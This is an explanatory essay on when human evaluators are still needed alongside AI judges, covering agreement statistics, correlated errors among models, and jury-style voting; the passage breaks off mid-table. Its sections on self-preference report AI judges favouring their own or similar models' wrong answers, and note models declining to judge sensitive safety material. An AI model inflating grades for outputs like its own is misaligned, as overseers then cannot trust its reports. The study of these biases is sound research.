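# Where human evaluators are still needed in AI evaluation

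## What evaluators do, and three reasons for using people

Evaluating a language model means grading its output, such as an answer to a question, a summary or program code. Developers use the grades to decide which version of a model to release, buyers use them to choose between products, and researchers use them to test new methods. Until about 2023, nearly all grades came from automatic tests and people, but many now come from AI judges. An AI judge is a language model prompted to rate, compare or find faults in the output of another model, called the evaluated model. People who do the same work are called human evaluators, or raters. A study's human panel is the group of people whose ratings serve as the standard.

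AI judges are fast and cheap, and on some tasks their grades closely match people's. Whether an evaluation still needs people therefore depends on which of several things they contribute to it.

### Forms of evaluation

Suppose a user asks a model to write a text message telling their grandmother when to expect them. The user's train leaves at 14:50 and takes 95 minutes. The model writes, "Hi Grandma, I get in at 16:35. Be on time." The train arrives at 16:25, so the time is wrong, and the tone is curt.

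The simplest evaluation is a test with a known answer. A program searches the message for "16:25", does not find it and records a failure. Such tests cost almost nothing, give the same result every time and work well for mathematics and programming. But they check only what their author specified in advance, so this program would pass a rude message that contained "16:25" and fail a kind one that gave the time as "twenty-five past four".

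A human evaluator can judge the message as a whole. In a single rating, the evaluator gives it a score, such as 2 out of 5, usually using a rubric, which is a written list of criteria (here perhaps accuracy and warmth). The evaluator may also compare the message with a reference answer, usually written by an expert. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), three experts compared each of 1,994 model answers with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1.

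In a pairwise choice, the rater reads two outputs and picks the better one. Chatbot Arena, a public website, uses such choices to produce a well-known ranking of models. A visitor writes a request, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad" (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*). Professional work takes much longer to compare. In *GDPval* (2025), a test built from tasks in real occupations, experts took over an hour on average per comparison.

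A rater can also mark the faulty passages. Here "16:35" would count as a serious error and "Be on time" as a minor one. Two raters who both gave the message a 2 may have marked different passages.

An AI judge can do all of this. Its prompt contains the request, the message and often the same instructions that a human rater would get, and it returns a number, a choice or a list of passages. The form of the judgment affects the result. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, compared thirteen models' ratings of single answers with their pairwise choices between the same answers. The most consistent model, GPT-5-Chat, reached the same verdict in both forms in 78% of cases when the answers came from six models of very different ability, and in 42% when all the answers came from one model and so were close in quality.

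### How researchers check a judge against people

Researchers usually check an AI judge by having it and people rate the same outputs, then comparing the ratings. A common statistic is the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's r measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's ρ does the same for their rank order. Neither changes if the judge scores every answer lower by the same amount. Han and colleagues give the example of a judge that scores answers about 0.3 points lower than people do. Its correlation with them may be 0.95 while its agreement, after a correction for chance, is only 0.45. Such a judge could still rank ten models, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know how many of the models' answers are acceptable.

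Plain percentage agreement has a different weakness. If people pass 90 of 100 messages, a judge that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time without having told one message from another. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of cases in which the two raters agree, and Pₑ is the share in which raters with the same pass rates would agree by chance. For the judge that passes everything, both are 0.9 and κ is 0. κ is 1 when the raters always agree and negative when they agree less often than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance. It is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. *Tiny Moves* (2026) prefers alpha for checking a judge because it extends to more than two raters. One version also counts ratings of 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than ratings of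 4 and 5.

Even a high kappa should be compared with how often human raters agree with each other. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, the AI judge and the human raters gave the same pass or fail verdict 96.2% of the time. Chance would have produced 57.6% agreement, so κ is about 0.91, which counts as almost perfect on the usual scale. But the raters agreed with one another 99.8% of the time, so the judge disagreed with a rater roughly nineteen times as often as another rater did. The automated grader in *GDPval* agreed with experts in only 66% of comparisons, but it was closer to the human level because the experts agreed with each other in only 71%.

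Researchers can easily get the figure for human agreement wrong. In most studies, they combine a panel's ratings of each output into one label, such as the median, and measure the judge against that label, but they measure the people against one another. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* that this favours the judge because combining the ratings smooths out individual raters' errors, giving the judge a steadier target than the people have.

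A small calculation illustrates the size of the effect. If each rater's score is the output's real quality plus a personal error, and the errors are independent of each other and vary as much as quality does, any two raters correlate at 0.50. A judge exactly as good as one of these raters correlates at 0.65 with the average of a panel of six, because most of the personal errors cancel out in the average. Comparing 0.65 with 0.50 makes the judge seem better than the raters, even though the example assumes it is equally good.

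The held-out-human comparison fixes this. The researcher compares each rater in turn with the combined rating of the other five. In the example, the result is again 0.65, and the judge's advantage is gone. (A slight difference remains, since the judge is compared with six people and each rater with only five.) The important figure is then the gap between the held-out raters' agreement and the judge's.

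Recent work still makes the unequal comparison. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) calls agreement among people the practical ceiling for an AI judge, but it compares the average correlation between pairs of raters to the judge's correlation with the raters' consensus. A judge measured against the consensus can exceed that ceiling without being better than any individual rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, add that there is no agreed value of kappa or correlation above which a judge may replace a person.

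### The spread of AI judges, and an early broad test

Cost explains much of the AI judges' success. Feng and colleagues obtained 19,500 pairwise judgements from a commercial model in under an hour for less than $7. They estimated that the same work by people would cost $81,981 and take 100 days. They extrapolated these estimates from a price and a reading speed per word fragment, and the 100 days assume one person reading around the clock, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

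*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 conference papers on text generation. AI judges appeared in fewer than 1% of the papers before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025. The share of papers using human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked an AI judge against human evaluators. A second survey, *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), found AI judges in half of the papers on long texts that it reviewed manually.

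In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, an early broad check, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) gathered 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had already rated. They named the collection JUDGE-BENCH and had eleven models rate the same items, where possible with the instructions given to the human raters. GPT-4o matched the human ratings best overall, with an average κ of 0.28 for categorical ratings and an average Spearman correlation of 0.50 for graded ones.

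These averages combine very different results. GPT-4o reached a κ of 0.84 when judging whether an output follows its instructions. It reached 0.72 when judging whether a summary keeps to the facts of its source, almost level with the 0.74 of a single human rater against the combined ratings. But it scored −0.24 on the safety of chatbot conversations, where people scored 0.27. This was partly because models often declined to judge sensitive material and the researchers filled the gaps with random labels. Random labels pull κ towards zero, though, and could hardly push it so far below, so the models must also have differed systematically from people. Two other patterns are a problem for anyone who wants to use an AI judge on model output. On graded ratings, every model agreed more with non-experts than with experts, and agreed more with people about human-written text than about machine-generated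 text.

The models in JUDGE-BENCH are long out of date, and its figures no longer describe what AI judges can do, but their agreement with people still depends on the task. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compared AI judges with human raters on explanations of why an image persuades people. GPT-5 matched the majority of three human raters almost perfectly on whether an explanation supports its own conclusion (99.6% balanced accuracy), but its κ was only 0.145 on whether the explanation fits the image. The much newer GPT-6 Astra, with better guidelines and five worked examples, reached 0.418 on that second question. In most of the remaining disagreements, the judge rejected an explanation that people accepted.

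### Three reasons for using a person

Figures like these show that the judge and people differ, but not why anyone should prefer the people. Those who do prefer them make three arguments, each of which needs different evidence.

One reason is detection, which means that people notice errors the judge misses, such as a wrong arrival time. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes several models taking the written examination for membership of Poland's National Board of Appeal. An examining committee marked the papers, and so did GPT-4o, which had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis in its prompt. The two gave similar marks for style, but GPT-4o was consistently more generous on substance and largely overlooked the legal and logical weaknesses that the committee listed. GPT-4o is far behind present models, so the case illustrates the failure but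 is not evidence of how common it is today. Detection by people would matter most where the judge and the evaluated model have correlated errors, meaning that they go wrong on the same items more often than chance would predict.

Other evaluations measure people's own response, so there is no separate fault to find. Whether the text message is warm depends on how grandmothers take it. An AI judge can only predict their reaction, though it may do so accurately. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) bases its statistical method on this view. It treats expert ratings as the quantity the researcher wants to know, and AI ratings as inexpensive additional measurements that help estimate it.

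People's responses to an AI system's work can be unrelated to whether the work is correct. In *GAUGE* (2026), a human panel rated 150 transcripts of conversations with AI agents that carry out tasks for users. The panel's satisfaction showed no significant association with whether the agent had completed the task (correlation −0.15). The same people would thus be the right choice for measuring satisfaction but useless for detecting failure. Some ratings are also not worth predicting. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people sometimes answer when they hold no real attitude, and that a judge's agreement with such answers is meaningless.

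The last reason for using people is that someone with authority has to decide what counts as good output. The wrong time and the curt tone are both faults, but how much each should lower the message's score is a decision about priorities. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) describes how a Dutch government organisation's advisory board made such decisions by choosing and ranking the values the organisation would use to evaluate language models. Six of seven members gave inclusion the highest possible score, and in discussion members held that a model may fail to answer as long as it is honest about its limits. An AI judge could have proposed the same list, but it would have had no authority to adopt it on the organisation's behalf.

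Standards also develop as evaluators apply them. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that even a fairly detailed rubric leaves borderline cases, which a judge has to settle if it must return a score. Its example is OpenAI's rubric for political bias in ChatGPT, which lists asymmetric coverage among the faults. Each time an AI judge grades a close case, it makes a political decision about how uneven the coverage of a dispute must be to count.

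### A judge that predicts its panel perfectly

The three arguments are easier to separate if we suppose that an AI judge gives every output exactly the rating that a certain human panel would give. The judge's quality is then not in dispute, which leaves the question of why people would still be needed.

If a judge predicts a panel's ratings perfectly, the panel is no longer needed for detection, because the judge catches every error its members would catch. It also misses the errors they would miss, so perfect prediction is a defect wherever a judge could have done better than its panel. A judge that is perfect for one panel may also be wrong for another. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with the ratings of two groups. The scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts and at 0.03 to 0.07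 with those of five crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. The crowdworkers' combined scores were reliable, so their ratings were not just noise. A judge that predicted the crowdworkers perfectly would be a poor substitute for the experts, who could still find errors it missed. Detection is the reason for using people that should weaken as models improve, probably at a different pace in each field, and only tests in that field can show how far it has weakened.

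If the judge returns the panel's ratings exactly, nobody needs to collect those ratings again. The argument from response then rests mainly on the need for new ratings as people's responses change. Chen and colleagues studied votes on pairs of models that had not changed. In fourteen pairs that visitors to Chatbot Arena judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024. Ratings of single answers therefore go out of date sooner than choices between two answers. A perfect predictor of the 2023 voters would have been too lenient a year later about whether an answer is acceptable, but still about right on which of two answers is better.

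A routine check can miss this kind of drift. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, examined 124,615 human reviews of papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR from 2018 to 2025. At first, reviewers gave higher scores to papers whose abstracts used long, elaborate general vocabulary. By the end of that period, when language models could write such prose for free, the effect had vanished (the coefficient went from +0.142 to −0.015). In early 2025, one family of models reviewed papers from all those years using a single prompt. The models rewarded the vocabulary at the same rate throughout, but their overall agreement with the human scores stayed ordinary. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports similar evidence on moral choices. Models trained on people's earlier answers became less accurate over time for one group of participants in three of four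 settings.

The argument still supports collecting a sample of new human ratings from time to time, but not a human rating for every output. Better models can make the sample smaller. A sufficiently capable judge might also predict how people's standards will change, but nobody could confirm its predictions without asking people again.

Authority remains a reason to use people even if the judge can predict their every decision, most clearly when the panel is a body like the Dutch advisory board. Medical ethicists debate almost the same case, over software that predicts which treatment an unconscious patient would have chosen. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* sets out the view that respecting the patient's autonomy simply means getting the right answer. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* reports Annoni's reply that autonomy also lies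 in taking part in the decision. The relatives and others who decide for such patients seem to side with Annoni. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, supporters and critics alike thought that doctors should offer them an accurate predictor if one existed, but the overwhelming majority insisted that the person deciding for the patient should determine how to use it.

Unlike the patient, the board can still decide, which strengthens the case for asking it. A board that decides can hear objections, give its reasons and change its mind, and others can hold it to account. Correctly forecasting its vote provides none of this. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly argues that decisions without understandable reasons look arbitrary even when they are correct. However, having the authority to set a standard does not make the standard good. As *Position* (2026) objects,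 majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms, and a process can be legitimate without producing good results.

More capable AI judges do not weaken the argument from authority. It may apply to more cases as they take over more evaluations, because each evaluation has its own borderline cases. But the argument supports less human rating than its defenders sometimes suppose. It requires only that the people entitled to set the standard, who may be few, review the cases that the standard leaves open. A crowdworker paid by the item has no more right than an AI judge to decide what counts as political bias, so this argument alone gives no reason to hire one.

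## The argument from shared training

The main reason to expect people to catch errors that an AI judge misses is that the judge and the evaluated model are both language models and may have learned the same mistakes. The argument has five steps:

1. Language models learn from overlapping data, by similar methods and partly from each other's output.
2. As a result, they tend to make the same errors.
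3. A judge tends to miss errors that it would make itself.
4. People's errors coincide less with those of models.
5. People therefore catch faults that a second AI judge would miss.

The message to the grandmother shows how this could happen. A model that converts the 95-minute journey to 1 hour and 45 minutes, instead of 1 hour and 35, will give the arrival time as 16:35 instead of 16:25. A judge that makes the same mistake will also get 16:35 and pass the message, as will any other judge with the same weakness. People make arithmetic mistakes too, but they probably wouldn't make this one.

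Each step of the argument holds only to some degree, so the argument cannot show that all evaluations need people. At most, it shows that a person would catch more of the errors the first AI judge missed than a second AI judge would. The size of that advantage depends on how much the errors of judges, models and people overlap.

### Common training

Most developers do not disclose what they train their models on, so the evidence of overlap is patchy. One exception is the Decider, a judge that the company Perplexity built on an existing open model, Qwen3.8-27B. The Decider's training code uses an OpenAI model to label some of the examples. Rao and Callison-Burch note in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) that this OpenAI model is a sibling of one of the judges they compared with the Decider. Other links may be hidden. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025),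 Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

However, shared training may not be the reason models make the same errors. Two models may fail the same question because it is hard, or because one wrong answer is especially tempting. People would probably fail those questions too, which would weaken the fourth step of the argument. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models' errors were only slightly more alike on harder questions. Kim and colleagues found that, on public leaderboards, models from the same developer or with the same base architecture agreed on wrong answers 2 to 8 percentage points more often than other models did. Both results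 suggest that training matters, but neither isolates its effect.

### How often models make the same errors

The largest study of the second step is by Kim and colleagues. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford University. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that usually had ten options, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% expected by chance. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and their deviations from the researchers' own ratings were also correlated.

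More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different developers. On Helm, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with other models' wrong answers about 5 points more often. Agreement can be higher still in specialised fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question about Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

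The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates the effect. Multiple-choice test writers design some wrong options to tempt anyone who half understands the question, so people might well agree on wrong answers more than a third of the time too. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others and that more accurate models may prefer these.

The 60% also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it leaves out how often two models fail the same question in the first place. Goel and colleagues constructed a measure that reflects both. They call it CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, and it has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

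CAPA = (cₒ − cₑ) / (1 − cₑ)

Here cₒ is the observed agreement, meaning the probability that two models pick the same option if each draws its answer from the probabilities it gives to the options. To calculate it for one question, the researcher multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The average over all questions is cₒ. The other term, cₑ, is the agreement expected of two unrelated models with the same accuracies:

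cₑ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)m

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, which roughly equal the models' accuracies. The value m is the chance that two random picks from the wrong options match, which is 1/9 when there are ten options.

Suppose two models each answer half of a set of ten-option questions correctly. Unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree on 0.25 + 0.25 × 1/9, or about 28% of the questions. If these two agree on 50%, CAPA is (0.50 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28), or about 0.31. A CAPA of 0 would mean they agree no more often than unrelated models.

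Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. CAPA rose with accuracy, so the more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

These models are far behind current ones, but Rao and Callison-Burch found similar overlap in September and October 2026. They compared three ordinary AI judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with Jev, which returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. All four applied the same criteria to material that human raters had already scored, such as essays, dialogues and chatbot answers. Jev's different design suggested that it would make different mistakes from the others.

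The ordinary judges tended to be wrong on the same items as Jev. The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets. The ordinary judges gave 252 verdicts on these items, and 96% repeated Jev's error. If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have done so. Each company's more expensive model did hardly better, and together these models repeated the error in 95% of their verdicts. For the Decider's most confident errors, the ordinary judges' figure was 86.5%, against an expected 48%. The effect was weaker across all of Jev's errors, where the share of repeats exceeded the expected level by 9 to 34 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

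### Whether these are really errors

The comparison of rubric judges counts a verdict as an error if it differs from the human label, but the label may be wrong. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human raters. This may be because the judges share a flaw, or because they share a reasonable reading of the criteria that the raters did not follow.

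On the essays written by people learning English, raters placed 36% of their scores at the top two levels, while neither Jev nor any of the ordinary judges placed more than about 4% there. The raters may have known conventions for awarding high scores that were missing from the judges' criteria. In other cases the raters disagreed among themselves, as they did on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several raters. Rao and Callison-Burch also list shared training and a reluctance to award top scores as possible causes, and say they cannot separate these causes with their data. They suggest giving the judges' instructions to untrained people. If those people also scored the essays too low, the instructions would be the cause.

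The ratings therefore don't show how much of the overlap comes from training, but models also share errors on questions with undisputed answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge whether statements were true. On a set of simple factual statements with almost no mislabelling, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.28.

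The same researchers demonstrated some shared errors without using labels. They gave models pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two models that both do this share an error. On three datasets, these contradictions alone showed that at least 2% to 11% of the statements two models both accepted were false. Measured against the labels, the figure was 8% to 37%, since models can also share errors without contradicting themselves. The models had to answer yes or no without reasoning first, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a current judge goes wrong, but they show that mistaken labels cannot account for all shared error.

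### Whether a judge misses errors it would make itself

Two models that give the same wrong answers may not approve each other's when acting as judges. Kim and colleagues used each judge model's own answers as the key for marking other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had given the same one. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own answers were different. These results apply to a judge that marks by solving the problem itself, and real judges may work differently.

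Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without reference answers. The 39 models also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, which the researchers used to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of the reason was that the more similar models were often more accurate. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41%).

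The effect was generally stronger for small judges, so it may be weaker in the much more capable judges now in use. Giving the judge a reference answer should weaken it further, since the judge then does not need to work out the right answer itself.

#### Self-preference

Similarity is greatest when a judge scores its own model's output. Researchers have long observed that judges rate such output highly, but this is self-preference only if the rating is higher than the quality warrants. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that simply comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with its scores for others' answers doesn't separate self-preference from quality, because its own answers may be better.

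Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated justified self-preference from bias by using mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, where they could check which answer was correct. Much of the apparent bias was justified. When only one of two mathematics answers was correct and the largest Qwen judge preferred its own, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the judge still preferred it in 86% of comparisons. Stronger judges made fewer errors than weaker ones but were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong.

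*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour their own work. As a control, it replaced a judge's own wrong or inferior answers with equally bad ones from another model. The judges favoured the replacements almost as much. Over 37,448 comparisons, only about 10% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control, although a clear bias remained for some judges, especially large ones.

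This result weakens the case for self-preference but supports the argument from shared training. It suggests that the judges erred mainly on questions they could not answer themselves, whoever had written the answer. Choosing a judge from another developer removes any favouritism a judge has towards its own text, but it does not help if the new judge fails the same questions.

LLM judges may also be biased towards familiar writing. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges rated text that was predictable to them more highly than people did, whether or not they had written it. A judge with this bias would favour any model that writes as it does.

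#### Checking and producing

A common reply is that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. In the train example, a judge can count from 14:50 to 16:35, get 105 minutes rather than 95, and see that the time is wrong, without having to convert 95 minutes into hours. A judge can thus catch a mistake it would have made as the writer.

This should help most where an answer can be checked by a different method, as with calculations and programs. It helps least with obscure facts, because a judge that does not know the fact has nothing to check the answer against. Across the eleven judges that Chen and colleagues tested, accuracy in answering and accuracy in judging correlated at 0.71 to 0.90, so the ability to check answers largely went with the ability to produce them.

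More reasoning before the verdict may also help. Chen and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to prefer their own wrong answers, but Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit after applying their control. In the comparison of rubric judges, the ordinary judges still repeated 97% of Jev's most confident errors at higher reasoning effort. If those verdicts were wrong only because the criteria omitted a convention, more reasoning could not have corrected them.

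High agreement with experts does not rule out shared failures either. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 clinical studies and report that judges often agreed moderately or strongly with experts. They also warn that judges may fail in the same ways as the models they evaluate. Both can be true, because a judge that misses faults can still agree closely with experts when most of the answers are good.

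### Whether people make different errors

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) test the fourth step most directly in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as factual claims, plans by AI agents and possibly deceptive model output. The majority verdict of three people was correct on 62.5% of the items, and the AI model Sonnet's verdict was correct on 65.3%. Errors correlated at 0.41 between people and models, and at 0.60 between Sonnet and a Gemini model. On 12.7% of the items, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong.

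The last figure would be smaller in many ordinary evaluations, because the researchers chose tasks on which models scored below 70%. The gap between the correlations is better evidence for the argument, but a correlation of 0.41 is far from independence.

The correlation between human and model errors is lower on other tasks. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 people and four models to tell authentic photographs of damaged goods and similar legal evidence from AI-generated ones. The models' errors were strongly correlated with each other, but people's errors were largely unrelated to the models'. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), a majority of senior experts and a specially trained model were both right on 24 of 89 items and both wrong on 20. Only the model was right on 32, and only the experts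 on 13. These counts give a correlation of about 0.03, so their errors were practically unrelated. The model was right more often, but the experts were right on 13 of the 33 items it got wrong.

People and models may also share errors, because models learn from text that people wrote, including its misconceptions, and developers train them further on people's ratings. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that people's and models' prediction errors are positively correlated, strongly so on a benchmark of forecasting questions. Prompting the models to reason differently from people did not reliably change this. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing one word in an everyday reasoning problem could raise or lower the accuracy of both people and models. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found similar proportions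 of each type of error in people and models. This is weaker evidence, because two groups can make the same types of error on different items.

Human raters' independence also depends on how they work. In the study by Shi and colleagues, raters who saw candidate answers from an AI model had 21% accuracy on items that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 37% without those answers. With another form of AI assistance, accuracy on items that the Gemini model got wrong was 22%, compared with 36% without it. The researchers compared separate sets of ratings and do not treat the difference as proof of cause, but it suggests that help from a model can keep people from making the corrections they are there to make.

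### What a person adds to a second judge

These correlations determine how much a second judge helps. Suppose judges A and B each miss 20 of 100 faulty answers. B would catch about 16 of A's 20 misses if their errors were independent, but none if both missed the same 20.

Gorbett and colleagues give the formula for the share of cases on which two judges both fail:

J = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

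Here p₁ and p₂ are the judges' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The first term is the overlap expected if the misses were independent, and the second is what the correlation adds. With both miss rates at 0.2, J is 0.04 + 0.16ρ.

A realistic value for ρ is 0.39, the average correlation that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found between the errors of nine AI judges. Correlations for individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. At 0.39, about 10 of the 100 faults get past both judges, so B catches about 10 of the 20 that A misses. The table also shows results for independent judges and for an unusually high correlation of 0.7.

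| Correlation between A's and B's misses | Faults that both miss | A's misses that B catches | Catch rate an independent person must exceed to add more than B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| 0.39 | 10.2 | 9.8 of 20 | 49% |
| 0.7 | 15.2 | 4.8 of 20 | 24% |

The last column assumes that the person's misses are independent of A's, so the person catches the same share of A's misses as of any other faults. Someone who catches 60% of all faults is less accurate than B, at 80%, but would find 12 of A's misses, while B, at a correlation of 0.39, would find about 10. The central claim of the argument from shared training is that a less accurate checker can add more if it misses different faults.

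However, this result is sensitive to the assumption that the person's misses are independent of A's. If the person's misses correlate with A's at only 0.2, the person must catch about 68% of all faults, instead of 49%, to match B, whose misses correlate with A's at 0.39. If the person's misses also correlate with A's at 0.39, the person must catch 80%, the same as B.

A person must also catch more faults to match a better judge. Suppose that B misses only 10 faults, still with a correlation of 0.39. It then catches about 13 of A's misses, and an independent person must catch 67% of all faults to match it. Even if B's correlation with A rose to 0.6, it would catch about 11. More accurate models have been found to make more similar errors, but they also make fewer errors, so they do not necessarily miss more faults together.

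For the same reason, choosing a second judge from a different model family may achieve little. Gorbett and colleagues used classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. When they paired models from different families, the average correlation between errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. The second judge's accuracy can matter more than its model family.

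The example also leaves out false alarms. A coin toss is independent of every judge and flags half of all faults, so it would pass the 49% threshold, but it would also flag half of the good answers. Something similar happened with the hardest images in the study by Tan and colleagues. The models detected about 6% of the fakes from one leading image generator, and people detected 48.5%, which was no better than guessing. People's detection rate was eight times the models', but a person's flag was almost no evidence that an image was fake.

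An evaluation therefore also needs a way to identify when the person is right. In the study by Shi and colleagues, someone who always knew whether to trust the people or the model would have been 78% to 79% accurate, compared with 75% for the same ideal choice between two models, so people added some correct verdicts that a second model did not. But the researchers tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings of people with models, and even the best rule for choosing between the two verdicts was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two alone.

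## What agreement between AI judges shows

An evaluator who doubts one AI judge can take a majority vote among several from different companies, a group researchers often call a jury. Even a large jury costs far less than human evaluators, but its members can all agree and still be wrong.

How strongly the judges' agreement supports an answer depends on how they reached it. If nine judges all make the same mistake when converting the 95-minute train journey into hours and minutes, they will all agree on the wrong arrival time.

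### The jury theorem and the effective number of votes

The usual argument for juries rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of k jurors (an odd number) picks the right one with the same probability p. If the jurors err independently, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(k, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over every i greater than k/2

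Here i is the number of jurors who are right, and C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose them. If p is above one half, P rises as the jury grows and approaches 1. When each juror is right 70% of the time, the majority in a jury of three is right 78% of the time, and the majority in a jury of nine is right 90% of the time. If p is below one half, larger juries do worse.

The theorem depends on independence. Nine jurors who always vote alike are right 70% of the time, the same as one of them. AI judges fall somewhere between these extremes, and a formula from survey statistics estimates where. It gives the effective number of votes, meaning how many independent judges would carry as much information as the jury:

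n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between two judges' errors, averaged over all pairs of judges. If a single vote has variance v, the average of n independent votes has variance v/n, and the average of k correlated votes has variance v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the formula.

Nine judges with a mean correlation (r) of 0.391 are worth n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Five such judges are already worth 1.95. As more judges are added, n approaches 1/r, about 2.6 here, so even a thousand judges with this correlation would be worth less than three independent ones.

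### Nine judges and a hundred people

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, in which Guneet Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main test used 1,000 pairs of short texts. For each pair, the judges decided whether the second text follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The answer can be unclear, for example when the first text says a woman is standing on a station platform with a suitcase and the second says she is about to take a train. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

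Kohli also estimated how well the same judges would have done if they had erred independently. Kohli sorted the pairs into three levels of difficulty by how much people disagreed about them, and recorded how often each judge gave each answer at each level. Kohli then ran a simulation in which every judge kept its usual error rates but voted independently of the others. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real majority.

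Kohli repeated the test on a second set of text pairs, on choosing the better of two explanations for an event, and on RewardBench, a collection of chatbot answer pairs in which the better answer is known.

| Test | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Predicted majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text pairs (MNLI) | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Text pairs (SNLI) | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
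| Explanations (AlphaNLI) | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
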